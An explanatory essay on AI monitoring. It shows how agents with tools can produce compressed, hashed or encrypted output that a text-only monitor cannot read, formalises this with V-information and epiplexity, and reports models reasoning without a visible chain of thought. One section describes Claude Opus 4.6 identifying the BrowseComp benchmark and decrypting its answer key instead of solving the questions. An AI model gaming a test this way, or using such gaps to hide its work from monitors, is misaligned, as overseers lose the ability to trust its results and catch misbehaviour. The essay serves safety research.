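# When an AI agent can compute what its monitor cannot

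## What does it mean for an agent to compute what its monitor cannot?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and acts by calling tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a code interpreter, search engine or file system. People give the agent a goal and let it choose its own strategy, which makes its behaviour harder to predict and verify, as Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, notes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The usual safeguard is a monitor, which is a model, program or person that inspects the agent's work and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful.

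Many monitors are now language models. AI companies, outside organisations and governments all run them, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that these monitors have become AI labs' main oversight of their own agents. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes the typical arrangement as one frontier agent monitoring another.

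The capability gap is the difference between what the agent can compute and what its monitor can compute at inspection time, when the monitor must judge with whatever data, tools and computing budget it has. This gap can exist even if the two are equally intelligent, or are copies of one model, because the agent may have a code interpreter and several hours, while the monitor has only a transcript and a second or two.

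### What a monitor gets to look at

A monitor has at least the agent's final output, such as an answer, file or message. It usually also has some of the tool calls, which are the commands the agent issued, and perhaps their results. Monitoring that uses only this information is called action-only monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the minimum level of monitoring, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A command that deletes a customer database is easy to recognise, but one that writes ten kilobytes of unreadable characters to disk could have almost any purpose.

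Many monitors also read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural reason to expect this text to be useful. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks that pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each word they produce. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as the model's scratch memory. Korbak and colleagues caution that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, and that a reader may not be able to understand what does.

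Their argument is about the model on its own, though. An agent with a code interpreter can also do long serial work there. It can write ten lines of Python that run for a billion steps, and its chain of thought need only contain "now I'll run the script".

A model's activations are the numbers inside the network as it computes. Reading them requires white-box access, which covers the model's weights and activations as well as its text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. Activations can contain information that the text lacks. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, which looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The rate was 0.8% for signs in what the model wrote and 6.5% for signs that appeared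 only internally. But a model's activations don't record what a separate program did to the data the model gave it.

Monitors vary a good deal in how much of this they receive. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, judges each action before it runs. A first pass outputs a single token, block or allow, and only the actions it flags get a second pass with written reasoning. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic deliberately strips out the agent's own messages and the tool outputs. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, as miclchen summarises it in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, receives the agents' chains of thought, messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A strong reasoning model reviews all of this at maximum effort within 30 minutes of the end of a session. OpenAI's monitor therefore has much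 more evidence to judge an action by, but unlike Anthropic's it can't stop the action, which has already happened.

### One report, saved three ways

Suppose a parcel company with 400 depots asks an agent which depot had the most late deliveries last month. The agent writes a twelve-page report in plain English. It then saves the result in three forms, each for an innocent reason. Each form involves a transformation, a computation that turns data into another form.

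To save space, the agent compresses one copy with gzip, a free public routine. A text-only monitor, which can read but cannot run anything, sees several thousand jumbled letters and digits beginning "H4sI". It may well recognise this as the opening of a gzip file written as text in the common Base64 encoding, but it still doesn't know what the report contains. Gzip replaces repeated phrases with pointers to their earlier occurrence and gives common symbols short codes, so a reader would have to work through the file bit by bit, and one slip can garble everything after it. Nothing in the file is secret, so a monitor with an interpreter can recover all twelve pages with one command.

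The second file replaces the report with a hash of its main finding, the name of the worst depot. Another team is going to repeat the analysis, and the company wants to compare answers later without leaking the first one. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and for a good one nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. With the standard function SHA-256, the monitor sees 64 characters that look random. It can hash all 400 names on the company's list of depots and look for a match, which takes a laptop well under a second. Doing this by hand is hopeless, because SHA-256 puts even a short name through 64 rounds of arithmetic, so the whole list takes 25,600 rounds, and a single wrong bit spoils a candidate. A match reveals only the name, since the file never contained the rest of the report.

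The third copy lists customers' addresses, so the agent encrypts it with a key that the company holds and the monitor does not. The encrypted copy looks like noise to the monitor. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for the monitor to guess the key even with an interpreter or a data centre. To check the copy, the monitor needs either the key or the unencrypted text.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that fits these files rather well. It scores reasoning text separately on legibility (whether a person can follow it without outside aid) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Text that nobody can read as it stands may still get a full coverage score if an expert who decoded it would find every step. When Emmons and colleagues scrambled good reasoning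 with Base64 and other methods, its legibility score fell from near 100% to between 0 and 50%. By analogy, the gzip file has full coverage but no legibility, and the hash has neither. The encrypted copy has full coverage for whoever holds the key and effectively none for the monitor. Computer scientists have formalized this dependence on the reader with measures of how much information a reader with limited computing power can extract.

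The same study found the ordinary, unscrambled reasoning of five models highly readable, with average scores above 95% on both measures. This is reassuring about what models wrote on hard benchmark problems in 2025, but it doesn't apply to a file that a tool has processed.

### Five sources of the gap

The monitor of the depot report may lack tools, computing time, keys or knowledge, records, or reasoning ability.

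The gzip file is a pure case of missing tools. The monitor knows what to do and has nothing to do it with.

Computing time starts to matter with the hash. A monitor with an interpreter can quickly check four hundred depot names. But if the agent had hashed a depot name together with a ten-digit parcel number, there would be four trillion candidates, too many to check before the monitor had to allow or block the next action. A monitor can also run out of time when no search is needed. A first pass that produces one token, like the one in Claude Code, doesn't have time to decompress anything.

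The monitor can't read the encrypted copy because it lacks the key. It can also fail because it lacks a fact that no one was hiding. For example, if nobody has told it that the 64 characters stand for a depot, it can't determine which list to try.

Missing records are easy to overlook because they concern the past. A monitor that receives tool calls without tool outputs may see the command that compressed "report.txt" but never see the plain-English report the file contained. White-box access would not supply that report or the script that processed it. Casper and colleagues classify source code, documentation and deployment details separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which full access to a model's internals does not include. They were writing about audits of AI systems, but the distinction also applies to monitors. A monitor could have every activation in the network and still lack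 the script.

The gap can also come from the monitor's weaker reasoning. Suppose the monitor unpacks the report and reads all of it. The agent has corrected the lateness figures for bad weather with a statistical method that is subtly wrong for this data, and the monitor can't tell, even though it has the tools, the time and the log. Weaker reasoning would cause this gap even if the agent had saved the report in plain English.

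The first four can partly substitute for one another. The table shows how much of the report's content a monitor can access with different equipment.

| The monitor has | Compressed copy | Hashed depot name | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the file | The format, no content | Nothing | Nothing |
| A code interpreter | Whole report | Nothing, unless it guesses which list to try | Nothing |
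| An interpreter and the list of depots | Whole report | The name | Nothing |
| An interpreter, the list and the key | Whole report | The name | Whole report |
| No interpreter, but a log that includes the original report | Whole report | Whole report | Whole report |

If a monitor's records include the original report, it doesn't need tools, time or keys to undo the transformation. But the log only shows the report's original text, so the monitor still has to trust that the saved file came from that report and not from some other text. It can check this by replay, which means running the recorded computation again from the same inputs and comparing the results. Replay requires an interpreter and, for the encrypted copy, the key and any random values the encryption program used.

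### Reading a program and running it

A monitor that sees tool calls can often read the agent's code. Sometimes this is as good as watching the code run, for example when one line of a script deletes a folder. But a short program can describe a very long computation. The script that hashes 400 depot names takes about five lines, and anyone who can read Python will see what kind of thing it does, but the code contains none of the 400 results. To get even one of them, a reader has to carry out every step exactly or have a machine do it, and a language model that predicts the hash without doing either is guessing.

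Running the code gives the exact result for that input, but it covers only the path the program took that time, whereas a careful reader can notice a branch that would run only on a later date. A later run may also differ from the first if the program checks the clock or fetches a web page that has since changed. Running untrusted code requires a safe environment. A monitor benefits from both reading and running code, but a text-only monitor can only read it.

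### Why harmless files count

Nobody in the depot example is hiding anything from the company. Whether the gap still matters there depends on what monitoring is for, and definitions of monitorability differ on this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. By that definition, a harmless encrypted file does not by itself make the agent less monitorable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. This definition also covers honest mistakes. If the agent named the wrong depot by accident, a monitor that cannot open the file would not notice.

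The broader definition seems better here, because the narrow one leads to the same problem. A monitor that cannot read a file cannot tell from its contents whether it is harmful. Suppose the agent saves 1,000 encrypted files of similar length, one of them harmful, and the monitor has no other evidence. The harmful file looks like the rest, so the monitor is equally likely to flag it. If the monitor flags 5% of files, it raises about 50 false alarms and has a 5% chance of catching the harmful one. Flagging every file would catch it but would also stop all the honest work. To tell the files apart, the monitor needs outside evidence, such as a log or a chain of thought.

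False alarms make a monitor less useful in deployed systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. A monitor that blocked every unreadable file would soon trigger this fallback, and the user would have to do the work the monitor was supposed to take over.

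Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when it is easy to re-sample, which means having the model produce a fresh action. This would work for the compressed report. If the monitor objected, the agent would save an uncompressed copy, and the company would lose some disk space. The encrypted report is harder because an unencrypted copy would expose the customers' addresses that the encryption protects, so the company has to decide whether its monitor should hold the key.

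## How can the same text inform one reader and not another?

The company can read its encrypted depot report and the monitor can't, although both have the same file. A measure of information that describes monitoring properly should give these two readers different scores. The standard measure, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, gives them nearly the same score.

### What Shannon's measure ignores

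Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 400 equally likely depots has log2(400), or about 8.6 bits. This uncertainty, called entropy, is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability of whichever outcome occurs. The mutual information between a text and an answer is how much learning the text lowers the entropy of the answer. This definition assumes a reader who can work out everything that follows from the text, however long that takes. The gzip file gives such a reader as much information as the plain report, because each determines the other.

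By Shannon's measure, encryption makes little difference to how much information a text gives a reader. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he separated theoretical secrecy, which holds against an enemy with unlimited time, from practical secrecy, which depends on the work needed to break the cipher. Most ciphers have only the practical kind. He estimated that if a cipher swaps each letter for another according to a secret table, about 30 letters of encrypted text are enough to leave only one message that makes sense in English. His formula divides the size of the key by the redundancy of the language, which for English is about 0.7 decimal digits per letter. A 256-bit key is about 77 decimal digits long, so some 110 letters of encrypted prose would be enough to determine the message. The depot report is far longer than that, so by this measure the encrypted copy gives the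 monitor nearly all of the report's information. The measure ignores the work of trying 10^77 keys to find the right one.

An exception is a cipher with what Shannon called perfect secrecy, where every message is exactly as likely after the enemy sees the encrypted text as before. The encrypted text alone then has no Shannon information about the message. But perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so the amount of key must grow with the amount of text. This is why most encryption uses short keys and relies on the amount of work needed to break it.

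In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that reads a model's prompt X and chain of thought Z, then guesses some property Y of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They prove that reading Z can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between Y and Z once X is known. The chain of thought is useless to every monitor if this mutual information is zero, but a real monitor may gain nothing from it even if the mutual information is large.

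Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trace a real monitor's shortfall to an information gap, which is its failure to work out from the reasoning what the agent will output, and an elicitation error, which is its failure to judge that output correctly. In the depot case, a monitor that cannot unpack the gzip file has something like an information gap, and one that unpacks it but misses the faulty weather correction has an elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models are not yet good at reasoning in hidden codes. That reason doesn't apply to an agent with tools, because it can use gzip to do the encoding.

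### Steps that are hard to reverse

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A printed telephone directory is a rough example. Finding Anna Kowalski's number takes seconds, but finding out whose number ends in 0142 means reading the book from the start.

Cryptographers need a much wider gap than that. They call a function f one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method can find an input that produces f(x) when x is random, except with negligible probability. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Because the definition requires x to be random, SHA-256 is a good candidate for a one-way function on long random inputs, but not on a short list like the 400 depot names. Modern cryptography rests on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

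Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can tell their samples apart noticeably better than by guessing. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates the idea with a coin toss in which Bob guesses how Alice's coin will land. While the coin is spinning, its motion already determines the result, but Bob can't distinguish that result from an undetermined one, so he still wins only half the time, as he would if he guessed before the toss. Instruments that record the motion exactly don't help him unless he can process the readings before the coin lands. If he connects them to a powerful computer, he may do much better. A text-only monitor with a complete gzip file is in the same position as Bob with instruments but no computer.

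Goldreich concludes that randomness depends on the observer's information and computing resources, and is not a property of the object itself. The main application is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### Counting only what a reader can use

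Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the measure itself. They call the result predictive V-information. In the form that suits a monitor, it is:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

Z is the text under inspection, and Y is what the monitor wants to know, such as which depot did worst. X is what it knows already, including the task and perhaps the list of depots. V is the set of methods the reader has for turning what it sees into a forecast, which gives each possible answer a probability. H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for the best forecaster in V when it sees only X. To calculate it, take the average of log2(1/p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer. H_V(Y|X,Z) is the same quantity when the forecaster also sees Z. The difference is the number of bits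 the text is worth to this reader. (Xu and colleagues defined the measure without X. *Data Checklist* (2024) credits the conditional version to a paper from 2021.)

Xu and colleagues require that V always let the reader ignore the text, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information.

With a smaller V, V-information can break the data processing inequality, the rule in Shannon's theory that no amount of computing on a text can increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues regard this as a merit. In their example, an encrypted text has almost no V-information for a reader that can only process natural language, and decrypting it creates some. Similarly, unpacking the gzip file gives a text-only monitor 8.6 bits about the worst depot, if all 400 were equally likely beforehand. V-information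 also depends on direction. A polynomial-time reader can compute a one-way function's output from its input but can learn very little about the input from the output.

### One fair bit

Suppose the monitor's only task is to determine whether the worst depot is in the north or the south, and the two are equally likely. Y is then one fair bit, and Z is the encrypted report. X gives no information about Y, so every reader starts with one bit of uncertainty.

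A reader with the key finds the answer and has no uncertainty left, so it gains 1 bit. A reader without the key can do no better than keep its fifty-fifty forecast, so it gains 0 bits. If a reader decodes correctly 90% of the time, perhaps because it works by hand and makes mistakes, its best forecast assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer it decoded and 0.1 to the other. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so it gains about 0.53 bits.

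| Reader | Uncertainty after reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Decodes correctly 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Decodes correctly 60% of the time | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Has no key and no method | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Shannon's measure would give the file a full bit in every row.

The 0.53 is an average over cases where the decoding is right and cases where it is wrong. When it is right, the reader's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The score for a single case is called pointwise V-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative even though the average over all cases cannot. Overconfidence makes the losses larger. If the same reader claimed to be 99% sure each time, its average gain would be only 0.32 bits. The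 definition doesn't penalise this, because it uses the best forecaster in V, but a test of a real monitor would.

### Structure and noise

Using the best forecaster in V also creates a loophole. Suppose V is "every program that runs in under a second". One of those programs has the company's key written into it, so the encrypted report counts as readable even for a monitor that has never seen the key. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that V-information limits how long a predictor takes to run but not how long it takes to find. V should therefore include only methods the monitor could find before it has to judge. Another solution is to average over fresh random keys, so that no program can have the right one built in.

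Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which separates the patterns a reader can learn from what merely looks random to it. They consider all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible values of some data X. They then choose the program P that minimises this total:

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and E[…] is the average number of further bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the winning program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X), and the other term is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and as much entropy as possible, since a very short program can say "all strings are equally likely" and no program can do better. A string that just repeats 01 scores low on both.

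Pseudorandom strings show the effect of the time limit. If a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output still has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the string, while the epiplexity stays close to constant. To these observers, the string looks like a million coin tosses and contains almost nothing they can learn.

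They demonstrate the split with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models on 100 million tokens of examples to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps, and tried three different rules.

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. Over 48 steps the pattern just moves 48 places and the colour flips cancel out. The models learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
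- Rule 30 is about as simple to write down, but it scrambles the row. The models made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was essentially zero.
- Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide. The models kept improving as they got more computing power, with medium entropy and high epiplexity.

All three programs are tiny, and each makes 3,072 updates (64 cells times 48 steps). A code interpreter would finish any of them almost instantly. So a trained model that could predict the rule 30 rows no better than random noise could predict them easily if it had the rule and could run it.

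In another of their experiments, the models faced a problem like that of the monitor that has to guess what went into a hash. The team ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the models. The models eventually reached the best possible score, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were in effect trying all 2^h possibilities.

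V-information is more useful than epiplexity for judging a particular action. Epiplexity isn't tied to any question, as Finzi and colleagues stress, so a file could be full of learnable structure that has nothing to do with whether the agent did harm. Epiplexity is more useful for predicting whether practice would help a monitor. A monitor could study a million well-encrypted files and be no better at reading the next one, but if an agent keeps using the same private abbreviations, its logs have a pattern that the monitor can learn.

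### Readable by whom, and for what?

Whether a text is readable therefore depends on the reader's resources, such as tools, keys and time, and on what the reader wants to know. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), which uses differences in V-information between readers to define hidden content, includes an experiment that shows why the reader's question matters. The team encoded models' reasoning with Rot13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet but leaves digits alone. A model that saw the encoded text could still predict answers from it about as well as from the original, because the numbers were intact. But it got much worse at spotting inserted remarks about being in a test, because those were made of words.

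More thinking time can also help a reader understand a text. In another of the team's experiments, a model read reasoning about coin flips in which "Sun" stood for heads and "Moon" for tails. It worked out the code more often when the researchers forced it to think for longer.

Testing with only one kind of reader can miss information that another kind could extract. An older study by Xu and colleagues found this problem in methods meant to remove sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from data about people. Developers train these methods against a neural network that tries to recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the type of network used in training, but other types could still extract the attribute. Similarly, one monitor may be able to read a file that another cannot.

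### Can anyone measure this for a real model?

These definitions are of limited practical use because nobody can list everything a large language model can do with a text. Shannon's measure is also hard to estimate from samples. McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that no method can use N samples to guarantee more mutual information than roughly the logarithm of N. The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) notes. Guaranteeing 50 bits would take about 10^15 samples.

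V-information does better in theory. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N labelled examples is close to the true value if V is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the guarantee is loose. For the fair bit, if no forecast goes below 1%, the part of the error bound that doesn't depend on V is still about a third of a bit with 10,000 examples at 90% confidence. The other part grows with the complexity of V, and it could easily be much larger if V includes everything a frontier model might do with a text.

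Measuring one particular reader is much easier. If a monitor judges 1,000 files with known answers and gets 90% right, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. That puts its gain on the fair bit between about 0.47 and 0.6 bits, if its confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers already make such estimates for language models, and *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) does so by prompting alone. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues warn that different models' probabilities are hard to compare, so they use a practical score such as accuracy instead.

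Such a test can't show that the reader did its best. A better prompt might have improved its answers, and a model might underperform on purpose, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out. If a monitor answers correctly far more often than chance, it can use the text. But a score at chance doesn't establish that the text is unreadable, because the monitor may have had a poor prompt or too little time.

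Epiplexity is harder to measure. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much each one learned from the data. Their quick method, based on how far the network's error falls during training, is partly heuristic and usually gives figures several times higher than their rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives a low-compute score for each small batch of data. A monitor that has a second or two to block an action can't train a network first.

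The objection therefore rules out a universal measure of a file's readability. A company can still test its chosen monitor on the kinds of files its agents produce, giving it the tools and time it will have in deployment.

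## What do today's agents compute out of their monitors' sight?

The agent in the depot example handed its work to tools. When an agent runs a script, the company can log the command and its output, and a monitor with an interpreter can replay it. But a model can also do a calculation inside its own network and write down only the result. The only trace of the calculation is then in the model's activations, which a monitor that reads text never sees.

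Tools can do far more computation than a model that writes nothing, because the model's layers limit how many steps it can take in a row. Without writing, it needs a tool to hash 400 depot names, but it can decide to leave an awkward figure out of a report without using one. There is recent evidence on computation both in tools and inside the model.

### The BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had twice stopped searching for an answer during this test and decrypted the answer key instead.

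The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* relates Anthropic's account of two cases. The model first searched honestly, in one case processing about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text) from dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred from the question's oddly specific wording that it might be taking a test. It wrote that "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset". GAIA is another test for agents, and the model ruled it out after checking 122 of its questions. It then went through other benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, whose public source code contained the encryption method and the key. Claude wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one case it then confirmed its answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

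The key to the benchmark's encryption was public, so it is fair to criticize The Decoder's headline for saying that Claude "cracked the encryption". The benchmark used XOR encryption, which combines each bit of the text with a bit of the key. Repeating the operation restores the text, so anyone with the key can decrypt it in a few lines of code. The harder part was working out which test the question came from, since nobody had told Claude that it was taking one.

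The agent chose, without any prompting, to write code that a text-only monitor could not run. Because the key was public, a monitor with an interpreter could have repeated the decryption, so the case doesn't show an agent producing something that no monitor could read.

Anthropic later corrected the scores in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. In runs where several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together, an improved detection pipeline flagged 11 answers that came from benchmark materials. Two came from the decryptions and the rest from other leaks. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got 8 right, so its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

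The multi-agent rate was 0.87% (11 of 1,266 questions), compared with 0.24% (three questions) for a single agent. Several agents searching at once presumably cover more of the web and are more likely to find a leak. But the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the three single-agent cases were additional ones that Anthropic's original pipeline had missed, and Anthropic re-checked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, Anthropic reports similar counts, with 11 flagged answers in multi-agent runs and 9 additional ones in single-agent runs.

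These counts include only successful attempts. In 16 other tasks, Opus 4.6 tried the same decryption strategy and failed, for example because the file was in the wrong format or a site required a login. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of working on the real question and never gave a usable answer. Altogether, it tried to decrypt the key in 18 tasks, or about 1.4% of the total.

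### What the log showed

A monitor can learn almost nothing about this from the final answers. Opus 4.6 got about 1,099 questions right in the original multi-agent runs. A monitor that saw only those answers might know that 1 in 100 came from benchmark materials, but it couldn't tell which, because the eleven that did were correct, like the other 1,088. The table shows what a monitor would have learned from different records of the two decryption cases.

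| The monitor sees | What it would learn |
|---|---|
| The final answer | The answer is correct |
| The tool calls | The agent searched for benchmarks, downloaded an answer file and wrote a program to decrypt it |
| The tool calls and their outputs | The same, plus the decrypted answers |
| The chain of thought | The agent suspected a test and decided to look for the answers |

A monitor like the one in Claude Code, which sees tool calls but not their outputs, would have had enough evidence here, because a reader could tell the program's purpose without running it. That would not be true of a program that compressed or encrypted an unknown file.

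Even with the log, Anthropic's original pipeline missed some of the answers that the improved one flagged. The length of the logs makes them hard to check. A monitor that can read a million tokens at a time needs 30 passes to read the log of one 30-million-token search, and it then has to connect a suspicion in one part with a download in another. It may run out of inspection time even if it has every tool it needs.

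It is also unclear what the monitor should object to. According to The Decoder, Anthropic doesn't treat the behaviour as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), classes it as a misuse of the system, though the entry's AI-written summary doesn't represent the OECD's official view. A monitor told to flag only forbidden actions could have read the whole log and let the agent continue.

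### Forty minutes of maths with no working

In the BrowseComp case, the chain of thought included the reason for the tool calls. A model that can do more of its thinking without writing it down may leave that reason out. In December 2026, AISI reported that this ability had grown sharply.

AISI's researchers gave models maths problems and measured how hard a problem each could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best of the models AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. These numbers, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time Astra took.

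In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought ("No-CoT"). They take tasks from 43 benchmarks in different fields and estimate how long each task typically takes a person. They then have the model do the tasks without any chain of thought and find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

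Suppose a model answers immediately and solves 95% of problems that take a human one minute, 75% of those that take ten minutes and 25% of those that take 160 minutes. Researchers would plot these results against the logarithm of the human time, because going from one minute to ten makes about as much difference as going from ten to a hundred. A smooth curve through the three points crosses 50% at 40 minutes. The model still fails a quarter of the ten-minute problems and solves a quarter of the 160-minute ones, so the 40-minute mark doesn't separate the problems it can solve from those it can't.

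AISI's figure also uses human time to measure difficulty. A student's 40 minutes include reading the question, trying things that don't work and writing out the algebra. A model may recognise the type of problem immediately and skip most of this, so the result doesn't show that Astra can do 40 minutes of step-by-step human thought without writing. Computing a hash would be a much tougher test, because each round of arithmetic needs the result of the round before and there is no familiar type of problem to recognise. Competition maths also differs from planning a long project in a company's computer systems.

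The increase is still large. Ward and colleagues found that the time horizon without a chain of thought had been doubling roughly every year. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years at that pace, but Astra made the jump in a single step. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems, but it fits Taylor and colleagues' remark that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

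Ward and colleagues worry that it will be harder for monitors to understand a model's motives and catch dangerous planning. How much harder depends on how much thought the misbehaviour takes. Many decisions relevant to monitoring take little. A person could decide in seconds to blame the wrong depot for the late parcels, and models long before Astra could probably have done so without writing out their reasoning. Longer unwritten reasoning matters more when a plan has many parts that depend on one another. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a long stretch of reasoning.

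### What a monitor loses when a model writes less

If the reasoning text contains less, the monitor must rely more on actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a monitor restricted to these did far worse than one that read the chain of thought. It also found that models became easier to monitor as they thought for longer and wrote more.

OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to the system card quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline for its Gemini 4 Argon. These measurements are more direct than the maths test, which only shows that a model could have left its reasoning out. They test whether a monitor can find evidence of something the model did wrong.

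If Claude had planned the BrowseComp decryption without writing the plan down, its tool calls would still have revealed it. The parcel company's agent is harder to monitor. If it encrypts a file and its chain of thought contains nothing about why, the monitor has only an ordinary command and an unreadable file, because the reason was only in the agent's activations.

### Why better models need to write less

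Astra's release set off an argument about whether developers should accept this loss. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes safety researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the chain of thought and to report how monitorable their models are. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

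Two months later, Pachocki and his colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of what causes the loss. They looked at two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. One is no-CoT capability, or how well the model performs without written reasoning. A model with only this ability can leave the reasoning out altogether. The other is chain-of-thought controllability, or how well the model can decide what its written reasoning contains. This ability lets it write a long chain of thought and keep particular things out of it.

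The study found that no-CoT capability rises as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that they are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average uncertainty in bits, which is 3 in this example.

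Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. If doing so also makes models better at unwritten reasoning, a developer can lose monitorability without training a model to hide anything. The link is plausible because text often leaves out the steps that lead to the last line of a proof or the output of a program, so a model has to do some of that work in its layers to predict the result.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and calls on all the frontier labs to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizons for their models, as OpenAI has done. Such a correlation has an obvious weakness. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, but they also differ in their architecture, size and later training, so a simple comparison between generations can't separate these causes.

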